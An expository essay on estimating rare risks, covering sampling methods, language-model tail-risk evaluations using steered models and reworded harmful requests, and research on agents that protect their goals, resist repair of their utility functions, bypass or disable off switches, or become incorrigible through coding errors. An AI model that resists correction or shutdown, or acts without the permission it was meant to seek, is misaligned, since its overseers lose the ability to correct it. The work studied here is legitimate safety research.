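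Until the event occurs, however, the forecaster who ignores it scores better under both rules. At a rate of 0.001 per step, there is a 37% chance that the event does not occur in the first 1,000 steps. An agent that chose between forecasters by their track records would trust the wrong one during that time.

Neither score depends on how much harm the event does. An agent could multiply each penalty by the size of the loss, but it would need an accurate u to do so.

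### Making rare events common in a simulation

An agent with a simulator does not have to wait for a rare event to happen. It can use importance sampling, which makes the event common in the simulation and corrects for this by weighting each simulated run by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose an agent knows from weather records that a severe storm has a 0.001 chance of occurring at each step, but doesn't know how often a storm floods the house. It sets the simulator to produce a storm in half of all runs.

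- A run with a storm has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
- A run without a storm has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

Suppose 50 of 100 runs have storms and the house floods in 20 of those. The estimated chance of a flood is then 20 × 0.002/100 = 0.0004 per step, with a standard error of about a fifth of that. If the agent simulated storms at their natural rate, it would need about 62,000 runs for the same accuracy, and there would be a 90% chance that the first hundred contained no storm.

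Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. They considered important events, such as storms, that occur independently of the agent's actions, and noted that conventional algorithms are likely to learn slowly if such events arrive at their natural rate. Their method assumes a simulator in which the probability of the rare events can be changed, and uses importance sampling to learn the value of a policy from the simulated data. They proved that their algorithms converge, both when the agent stores a separate value for each state and when it approximates the values with a function.

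The method removes much of the estimation error, but it doesn't correct a false belief about how likely the storm is. An agent that put the chance of a storm at one in a million would give each storm run a weight of 0.000002. It would then estimate the chance of a flood at 0.0000004, which is a thousand times too low, however many runs it simulated.

Importance sampling can also make matters worse if the agent raises the probability of the wrong event. Suppose burst pipes also flood the house, in one out of 10,000 runs without a storm. A hundred runs would almost certainly miss such a flood. If one run did include a burst pipe, its weight of 1.998 would add 0.02 to the estimate, about 40 times the true chance of a flood from all causes.

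### Building a rare event from common parts

Sometimes an agent can estimate the chance of a disaster from ordinary experience, without a simulator and even before the disaster has happened. Suppose a storm occurs on 1% of days and a flood gate fails to close on 10% of attempts, so the chance of a flood is 0.001 a day. In 10,000 days there are about 100 storms and 10 floods. If the agent estimates the flood rate by counting floods, the standard error is about 32% of the rate. If the staff also test the gate every day, the agent can estimate the storm rate and the gate's failure rate separately and multiply them, which reduces the error to about 10%.

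Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses this. The agent updates the value of each state from its estimate for the next state, instead of waiting for the sequence to end. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) shows that, in processes with a finite number of states, one version of the method reaches a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than direct counting.

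The saving depends on describing the states correctly. If the gate jams more often in a storm than in a test, the agent has wrongly merged two states, and multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure. More tests in calm weather would only make the agent more confident in that figure.

Splitting methods also divide a rare event into likelier stages, but they do so in a simulator. In a version called subset simulation, an agent might begin with 1,000 simulated seasons and keep the 100 with the highest water. It makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more seasons, accepting a change only if the water still reaches the level that qualified the original 100. From the resulting 1,000 seasons it again keeps the highest 100, and repeats the process. If 60 of the third set of 1,000 seasons end in a flood, the estimate is

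0.1 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.0006

This takes 2,800 simulations. The same number of ordinary simulations would contain fewer than two floods on average, too few for a useful estimate.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models suit these methods because researchers can run them repeatedly under identical conditions. Someone with access to a model's weights can also calculate the exact probability of any reply, so there is no equivalent here of the false belief about storms that spoiled the flood estimate. The total probability of harmful replies is still unknown.

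In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write a deceptive email to obtain someone's bank details. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

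To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which made harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the unsafe version and gave each answer x the weight

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version)

The method generally matched the results of direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It could estimate probabilities of about 0.0001 from 500 samples, whereas direct sampling with the same number would find no harmful answer 95% of the time.

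A good estimate for one request may not hold for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewording that raised it most. Some of their estimates for the original wordings are as low as 5 in a trillion. They checked their estimates by directly sampling 10,000 answers per request, which is too few to confirm figures that small.

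Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, varied the prompt instead, which requires no access to the model's weights. They used subset simulation to look for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high setting for reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens (word fragments) on about 3.4 prompts in 10,000. They estimated this rate from 3,700 evaluations, using intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found about one such reply. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

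These probabilities are for artificial prompts, which a random procedure assembles from the vocabulary of a small helper model. They depend heavily on the choice of helper. Qwen3.8-27B's chance of giving a highly repetitive reply was 5% with one helper and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures as a common basis for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates in actual use. They checked the method against direct sampling in only four cases, and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

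### The sampler must know roughly where to look

All these methods require someone to define the event in advance and have some way to tell which runs are getting closer to it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows how important this is. The method generates many replies at once from the original model and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups. It then copies replies in promising groups and drops some from the others, adjusting the replies' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average.

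The test of splitting used a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Splitting did worse than direct sampling when unfinished stories were sorted at random, with 91% of runs returning an estimate of zero, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time. Sorting by how toxic the story was so far also did worse than direct sampling, because the opening words seldom show whether a story will become toxic. The best version sorted first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity, and it was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

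Liu and colleagues estimated the reference probability for this comparison from about a million direct samples, which at that rate contain only 13 toxic stories. By the earlier calculation, 13 occurrences determine the rate only to within about half its value, so small differences between the methods' average estimates mean little.

An agent can also underestimate a risk if it searches for too narrow a kind of event. Liu and colleagues generated samples for one definition of a toxic story, then reused them after widening the definition to include milder cases. Their own method stayed within a few percent of the reference in most versions. Angell and colleagues' method, which had targeted only the original kind of story, gave an estimate 58% too low. Importance sampling is correct only if the altered model can produce every reply that the original model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this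 by mixing some of the original model back in, but most small samples will still miss any kind of reply that the mixture seldom produces.

Some rare events give no warning, which makes them hard to search for. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on children's stories to search for stories that were unusually hard to read. They repeatedly rewrote the end of a story from a random point and favoured changes that made it harder to read. This produced stories well beyond anything in the training data, including one in which the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. The search could approach this extreme gradually because readability changes by degrees. Dorman and colleagues note that for a property that is almost always absent, researchers need to build a smoother measure that rises as the property gets closer. Building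 one requires some knowledge of what usually precedes the property.

Splitting uses only the ranking of outcomes, which makes it attractive for an agent with a distorted view. A u that understates large losses still ranks them below smaller ones, so the agent can find the worst outcomes and estimate their probability correctly. However, u and w still distort any decision the agent bases on that estimate.

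### Events that the learner does not survive

Agents cannot rerun most real-world situations. If a hazard would destroy the agent, the agent can never observe the 15 occurrences it needs for a rough estimate of the hazard's rate. It can apply the rule of three to its own survival, but that gives only an upper limit on the rate, and the agent has to run the risk to obtain it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a common standard for successful learning makes this risk unavoidable. The standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's performance to approach the best possible in every environment it considers. If an agent permanently stopped trying some action, it could miss much higher rewards in an environment that fits everything it has seen, and so fail the standard. An agent that meets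 the standard must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often.

It follows that every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent in the second state incapacitated, as it would be if locked in a padded cell. They note that the word doesn't always fit, since a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven", where rewards stay near their maximum forever and it could safely stop exploring. Their results hold without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time.

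An agent that is certain to be destroyed eventually can still survive for a very long time. Suppose an agent explores at step n with probability 1/n, and each exploratory step has a 1% chance of destroying it. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, so the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. But it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps, and that chance falls to a half only after about 10³⁰ steps. If the agent instead explores with probability 1/n², it takes fewer than two exploratory steps on average over its whole existence. It then has a 98% chance of surviving forever, but it leaves nearly everything untried. The theorem is therefore stronger as an argument against requiring success in every conceivable environment than as a forecast of what will happen to a particular agent.

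Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dropped that demand and designed an agent that avoids unfamiliar risks. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

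Suppose the agent's usual route is worth 0.6, and it has three models of a shortcut:

| Model of the shortcut | Probability | Value of taking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast and safe | 0.90 | 1 |
| Slow | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Fatal | 0.02 | 0 |

The shortcut is worth 0.94 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the top two models, values the shortcut at 0.5 and stays on its usual route. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the top model and takes the shortcut. The pessimistic agent avoids the shortcut only if β is high enough to include the dangerous model.

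A pessimistic agent left to itself would never discover that the shortcut was safe. Lee and colleagues criticise worst-case methods for this reason. They argue that when black swans are among the possibilities, these methods lead to impractical choices such as avoiding all risky activities. Cohen and Hutter address the problem by adding a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. At any step the agent may hand control to the mentor and watch what happens. If the mentor takes the shortcut safely, the agent assigns less probability to the model in which the shortcut is fatal, and can begin to use the shortcut itself.

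They proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an event that has no precedent in its history, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose. The designers don't need to list the dangerous events in advance, which is an important advantage over the sampling methods. However, the agent is an idealisation, because it has to weigh an enormous number of world models at every step.

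The guarantee also depends on what the mentor has already done. If the mentor has gone without insurance, that sets a precedent, and the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing the same. Some risks pass from the agent to the mentor, who has to take the shortcut before anyone knows whether it is safe. A mentor also does not correct a distorted u, because the agent applies u to the mentor's losses too.

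## Arguments about whether an agent would want correction and whether accuracy is the right aim

An agent may prefer to keep its u even when it has good outside evidence that its u is wrong. For example, the agent that registers a loss of 1,000 as 100 can buy full cover against a 1% chance of that loss for 5 a year. Suppose someone offers to repair its u, and the agent foresees that it would then buy cover every year. By its present u, cover costs 5 and saves an average of 1, so the agent refuses the repair because it would be worse off by 4 a year. By the true reward, cover saves an average of 10, so the repair would make the agent better off by 5 a year.

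### Why agents protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all AI systems that can improve themselves will protect their utility functions from modification. Such a system uses its current utility function to rate the results of possible actions, then picks the action with the highest rating. A future version with a different goal would usually achieve less of what the present version values. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot built to win chess games, which would resist having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. The argument applies whether the system's goals are good or bad.

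An agent sometimes has reason to change its own utility function. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and shows this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. The 2013 essay adds agents under pressure, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products. In each case the agent changes because its present utility function favours the change, whether or not the change makes it more accurate. The insurance agent would likewise accept the repair for a payment of more than 4 a year. If it acts for an owner who bears the true costs, the owner gains 5 a year from the repair and could afford that payment, but would offer it only if they already knew about the distortion.

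Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In one version of their model, the agent chooses at every step both an action and the utility function it will use next. They compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and overlooks that a new one would change what it does.
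- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but foresees how a new one would change its actions.

Applied to the offer of a repaired u, their definitions give these average values per year:

| Agent | Without the repair | With the repair | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | −1 | −5 | Refuses |
| Ignorant | −1 | −1 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | −1 | −5 | Refuses |

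The hedonistic agent refuses the repair because it would make its situation look worse. It would then see the loss at full size, and its best option would be to pay 5 for cover. It would much prefer a utility function that rates everything as perfect, and Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting one is optimal for it. The ignorant agent might accept the repair by chance, but it might just as easily accept a change that ruins it.

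Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of the realistic agent will act optimally by the original utility function. Their proof doesn't need the assumption, made for an earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. This is reassuring if the original function is right, but if it is wrong, the agent will keep acting on it and, as they acknowledge, will resist its designers' attempts to change it. They add that if learning works by altering the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

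The theorems assume an agent that can rewrite itself at will and knows what each change would do. Many learners have no such choice. A program that updates its estimates by a fixed rule has no step at which it could reject an update. People are somewhere in between. They can't simply choose what to fear, but they can avoid experiences that might change those fears.

### Errors that an agent has reason to fix

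An agent with a bad goal still benefits from accurate beliefs. Suppose an agent with an accurate u can buy cover for 15, and thinks the yearly chance of losing 1,000 is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. It expects to lose 20 a year without cover, so it buys. If it could find out the true chance, it would go without cover at 1% and buy it at 3%, for an average cost of 12.5 instead of 15. By the agent's existing utility function, the information is therefore worth 2.5 a year. Omohundro says more generally in his talk that a system which learns faster will perform better forever after, whatever its goal.

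This motive applies only to information that could change a decision. The agent that registers the loss as 100 would decline insurance priced at 5 whether the chance of the loss was 1% or 3%, so it would pay nothing to find out which.

A distorted w is a mixed case. An agent with w(0.01) = 0 that uses w to judge an offer to repair w will refuse, because it counts the price of the insurance it would start buying but not the benefit. But it can discover the mistake from its own accounts. Suppose a neighbour pays each of two agents 2 a year to take over a 1% risk of losing 1,000.

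| Agent | Average yearly result it expects | Average yearly result in its accounts | True average yearly result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate u, w(0.01) = 0 | +2 | −8 | −8 |
| Registers 1,000 as 100, accurate w | +1 | +1 | −8 |

Both agents lose the same amount, but only the one with the distorted w is disappointed. Omohundro expects this kind of pressure to make agents more rational, because others profit from their inconsistencies. He adds that a self-improving system will try to remove even weaknesses that nobody exploits yet. This pressure doesn't correct an agent that is consistent but has the wrong u, because by its own measure it never loses.

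### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

So far the agent has treated its present u as the final standard. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse for the robot if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot values her decision as information, just as the insurance buyer valued information about the odds.

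For example, suppose an agent is considering whether to cancel its owner's insurance, which costs 5 a year and covers a loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The loss seems to be 100, but the agent thinks there is only a 70% chance that this is right and a 30% chance that the loss is 1,000. On average, cancelling would save the owner 4 a year if the loss is 100 and cost the owner 5 a year if it is 1,000.

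- Cancelling at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3.
- Keeping the cover is worth 0.
- Asking an owner who knows the size of the loss is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the owner will stop the cancellation if it would do harm.

The agent therefore asks. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 2.8 − 4.3e, which is better than cancelling immediately if e is below about 35%. The more confident the agent is, the lower the owner's error rate must be for asking to be worthwhile.

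| Agent's probability that the loss is 1,000 | Value of cancelling at once | Value of asking a reliable owner | Error rate above which it stops asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 5% | 3.55 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the result in the last row holds in general. A robot that is certain what the human wants has reason to defer to her only if she never errs. Sometimes a robot should not defer. They point out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

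*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot has less reason to defer to people as it learns. If people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model of them does better by working out what they want than by obeying every order. Eventually it obeys only the good orders. Such an agent accepts correction to get information, so it stops accepting it once it has learned all it can. If it has reached a wrong conclusion by then, it will resist correction as firmly as an agent that was certain from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

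An agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code that deletes files. The code works on either an old operating system or a new one, but not both. The assistant knows which system the code works on, and the human knows which system is running. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely and have the following payoffs.

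| System | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In this example the human gains from the assistant's independence because the two share a goal. But someone who saw only that the assistant had acted without permission could not tell whether it shared the human's goal or had a bad one.

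### When the agent misreads the correction

An agent that is unsure of the true reward can still be wrongly certain about what the owner's behaviour reveals. Suppose the agent again gives a 30% chance to the loss being 1,000. It is also sure that owners irrationally overvalue cover against small losses, so they object to a cancellation 80% of the time when the loss is 100 but only 40% of the time when it is 1,000. In fact, this owner objects because the loss is 1,000. Each objection halves the agent's odds that the loss is 1,000. If the agent treats each objection as separate evidence, three objections lower the probability it gives to that loss from 30% to about 5%, and further objections make it more confident in cancelling.

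Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have a similar effect. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and prefers it either way. The robot can learn only about θ from the human's orders, so no order, including one to shut down, can stop it from taking the risky action. In 5% of cases, the code has the error and θ is 1, so the robot takes an action worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average result, and the other 95% contribute at most 1.9, so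 the average is negative whatever the human does.

Carey's robot is uncertain about the reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the part that is wrong. If the designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can achieve a positive average. For example, she can always order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She then gets 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the states where she can shut it down, because a faulty robot that knows about the override has a reason to avoid them.

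Other work identifies more things that the agent must get right. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the human never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something people care about, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, so they recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

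They also describe how a robot could notice that its model is missing something. With one standard method of estimation, a robot with a complete model should almost always obey a person's first order. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should obey for now. The robot can diagnose itself this way without knowing the true reward, but it does need a person whose orders are usually sensible.

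Designers can also stop relying on the agent's judgement of its own interests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward. It proposes using several reward functions in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. For the insurance agent, this would mean accepting the repair to u however large a loss the present u assigned to it. The agent would then accept bad repairs as readily as good ones, so its accuracy would depend on whoever made them.

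### Errors that cancel out

An agent that refuses a correction may be right to do so, even judged by the true reward, because if u and w err in opposite directions, repairing only one can make the agent's choices worse. The table shows four agents that face the usual 1% chance of losing 1,000 and register the price of cover correctly.

| Loss of 1,000 registers as | Weight on the 1% chance | Most it will pay for cover | True average cost when cover is 5 | True average cost when cover is 50 |
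| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 50 |

The agent in the second row treats the loss as a tenth of its true size and ten times as likely as it is, so it chooses exactly as an accurate agent would. Correcting only its w makes it decline cheap cover (third row), while correcting only its u makes it buy overpriced cover (last row).

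Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, prove a more general result about an agent that accepts or rejects bets with one possible gain and one possible loss. The agent's value function shrinks large amounts relative to small ones, and they look for the probability weights that bring it the highest average payoff. If the function treats gains and losses alike, the best weights exaggerate the probability of the less likely outcome. This helps offset the shrinking, because in a bet that is close to fair, the less likely outcome must be the larger one, which the function shrinks more.

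Suppose the value function takes the square root of each amount, and a bet offers an 80% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of losing 500. The bet loses 20 on average, so the agent should reject it.

- With accurate weights, the gain counts as 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the loss as 0.2 × 22.4 = 4.5, so the agent accepts.
- The best weights for this value function replace the odds with their square root, so that odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. The gain then counts as 6.7 and the loss as 7.5, and the agent rejects the bet.

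Economists call such a solution second-best, because it is the best available if the flaw is assumed to be fixed. Here the compensation is perfect, but Herold and Netzer prove that this happens only if the value function raises gains and losses to the same power. In a simulation of bets with two gains and two losses, even a square-root agent with the best weights averaged a payoff of 0.2707, slightly below the maximum of 0.2714. Herold and Netzer don't give the payoff with accurate weights, so these figures don't show how much the distortion of w helped.

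The best weights resemble those that Tversky and Kahneman found, and Herold and Netzer suggest that human probability weighting may have evolved to offset an older distortion of value. If so, people with more strongly curved value functions should also have more distorted weights. Using published estimates for 45 countries, Herold and Netzer found that this correlation was about 0.23 for gains but only 0.02 for losses. This is weak support for their suggestion in the case of gains, and almost none in the case of losses, including rare disasters.

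The result gives no reason to preserve the distortions that produce S-black swans. An agent that understates a loss and also gives it no weight makes two errors in the same direction. If it treats a loss of 1,000 as 100 and raises its weight on the 1% chance of that loss from 0 to 0.01, it will start to buy insurance priced below 1. That price limit is still much too low, but correcting the weight alone does no harm.

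### Exaggeration in agents with limited resources

An agent may benefit from exaggerating extremes even if its u is accurate. The psychologists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in a 2018 paper that people who can imagine only a few possible outcomes before deciding should give extra attention to the extreme ones. Suppose an agent imagines ten possible years before deciding whether to buy cover at 5. If it imagines losses at their true rate of 1%, it has a 90% chance of imagining none and wrongly declining. If it instead imagines a loss half the time, and gives each imagined loss a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to make up for this, it buys cover about 95% of the time.

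This is importance sampling again, applied to the outcomes the agent imagines. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu use the idea to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. Herold and Netzer mention related work by Netzer and others in 2021, which found that oversampling rare events can be optimal together with a distorted value function. In that work, how distorted the agent's choices look depends on how well it understands the risk. Both arguments assume that the agent can tell which outcomes are extreme. An agent that uses a distorted u to decide what to imagine will neglect the losses that u shrinks.

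In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished the measure by which a designer judges an agent from the reward function the agent tries to maximise. They asked which reward function leads to the best results by the designer's measure, a question that became known as the optimal reward problem. For an agent with unlimited time and computing power, the designer's own measure works as well as any other reward function, but a limited agent may do better with a different one.

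For example, suppose an agent considers only the current year's reward. Maintaining a flood gate lowers the true reward by 5 this year and prevents a loss of 20 next year. An agent with the true reward skips the maintenance. If the designer adds a bonus of 6 for maintenance, the agent does the work and gains 15 in true reward over the two years. The bonus makes the agent's u inaccurate, but correcting u would lead the agent to skip the maintenance again and lose 20 the following year.

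### The case for accuracy

Compensating errors depend on circumstances that can change. The agent in the second row of the earlier table behaves perfectly as long as its only hazard is a 1% chance of losing 1,000. If it then faces a 1% chance of losing 50, which its u values correctly, it will pay up to 5 for cover worth 0.5, because it still gives the chance a weight of 0.10. If instead the original hazard becomes ten times as common, and the agent gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.20, it values going without cover at −20 and declines cover priced at 50, although the true average loss is now 100. The flood-gate bonus has the same weakness, because the agent will keep paying for maintenance after someone installs a gate that doesn't need any.

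Herold and Netzer's result is somewhat more robust than these examples. Without loss aversion, the agent should give unlikely outcomes extra weight whatever mix of bets it meets, though the best amount generally depends on the mix. But this holds only while u stays distorted, so an agent that later corrects its u will have to correct its w as well.

Ordinary trial and error may never lead the agent there. If it starts from the second row, making either repair alone worsens its results at one of the two prices and improves them at neither. Making both repairs leaves its results unchanged. An agent that keeps only the changes that improve its results will therefore stay as it is until it meets a different hazard. Herold and Netzer cite the economist Jeffrey Ely, who makes a similar argument that in evolution, small improvements that leave everything else unchanged are much more likely to arise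 than a complete redesign, so a species can accumulate makeshift fixes forever.

### Choosing between safe and accurate perception

Many different choices of u and w meet Lee and colleagues' standard of safe perception. All four agents in the table meet it because each gives the loss some weight, but when cover costs 50, one of them loses five times as much as the others.

The standard sets no limit on caution, since an agent can fail it only by underrating a danger. An agent with an accurate u that gave a 1% chance of losing 1,000 a weight of 0.5 would count as safe, although it would pay up to 500 for cover worth 10. With twenty such hazards, it could spend 10,000 a year to avoid average losses of 200, and might have nothing left to guard against a likely danger. Lee and colleagues criticise worst-case methods for excessive caution, but their own standard also allows it.

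Some caution is still worthwhile when a loss could ruin the agent, and a limited agent may need a bonus or an exaggerated risk to act well. An agent can have these advantages without distorting its records. It can record the chance as 1% and the loss as 1,000, and separately adopt a rule of paying up to three times the average loss, or 30, for insurance against ruin. If the chance rises to 2%, the same rule raises the limit to 60. If the agent grows rich enough to absorb the loss, it can drop the rule without relearning the odds.

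## Laboratory experiments with people

People can learn the odds of a gamble from a description or by trying it out, and they choose differently in the two cases. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment read the probabilities on a screen and gave the small ones too much weight. People who learn the odds by trying the gamble tend to choose as if they gave small probabilities too little weight, which is the error that leaves an agent uninsured. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Its cause matters for self-correction because more data can correct estimation error but not a distorted weighting function w.

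### Choosing after trying

In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. In one problem, with 48 participants, one button always paid 3 points and the other paid 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Participants saw what they had earned after each choice, but never the odds. They chose the risky button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same gamble to people in a 1979 study, only 20% chose it.

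Barron and Erev's participants differed from Kahneman and Tversky's in two ways, since they learned from experience and also chose repeatedly. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, separated the two. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read descriptions of the gambles. The other half clicked on two buttons as often as they liked, with no money at stake, and then made one choice that counted. Each problem had 25 students in each group. Four of the problems offered a gamble against a sure amount:

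| Gamble | Sure amount | Chose the gamble after a description | Chose the gamble after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The last problem resembles the insurance decision. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Most students who knew the odds took the sure loss, while most of those who had sampled took the gamble. The rarest event in the experiment was a win of 32, which had a 2.5% chance. When the alternative was a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the students who knew the odds preferred the rarer prize, compared with 12% of those who had sampled.

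Averaged over the six problems, 41% of the students in the sampling group chose the option with the higher expected value, compared with 51% in the description group. The samplers did better only in the two problems where neglecting the rare outcome happened to favour the better option.

The participants also had little reason to try harder. A point was worth 2 cents, so choosing the worse option cost at most 0.4 cents on average. Olschewski (2023) notes in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of this research uses the same simplified task, in which people choose between two options after seeing samples of numbers. Because the payoffs appear as numbers, participants can read off the true reward. These experiments therefore provide evidence about beliefs and w, but almost no evidence about whether people can correct a distorted u.

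### Events missing from the sample

People in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. An event with a probability of 10% has only a 52% chance of appearing in seven draws, and an event needs a probability of about 35% to have a 95% chance of appearing. Eighteen of the 25 students given a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw that outcome.

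Small samples give most people a wrong estimate of a probability even when the average of their estimates is right. Suppose 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and each press has a 10% chance of producing some event. About 392 of them will see the event once or never, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, and this affected their choices. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of those who had seen it too seldom chose the option that could produce it, compared with 50% of the others.

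A good part of the description-experience gap is estimation error. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 datasets. In these, 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling, and 2,208 people made about 31,000 choices from descriptions. The gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how it was measured. For choices between a gamble and a sure amount, it was about 20 points and grew as the event became rarer. In 36% of the sampled problems, the person had missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest single cause of the gap.

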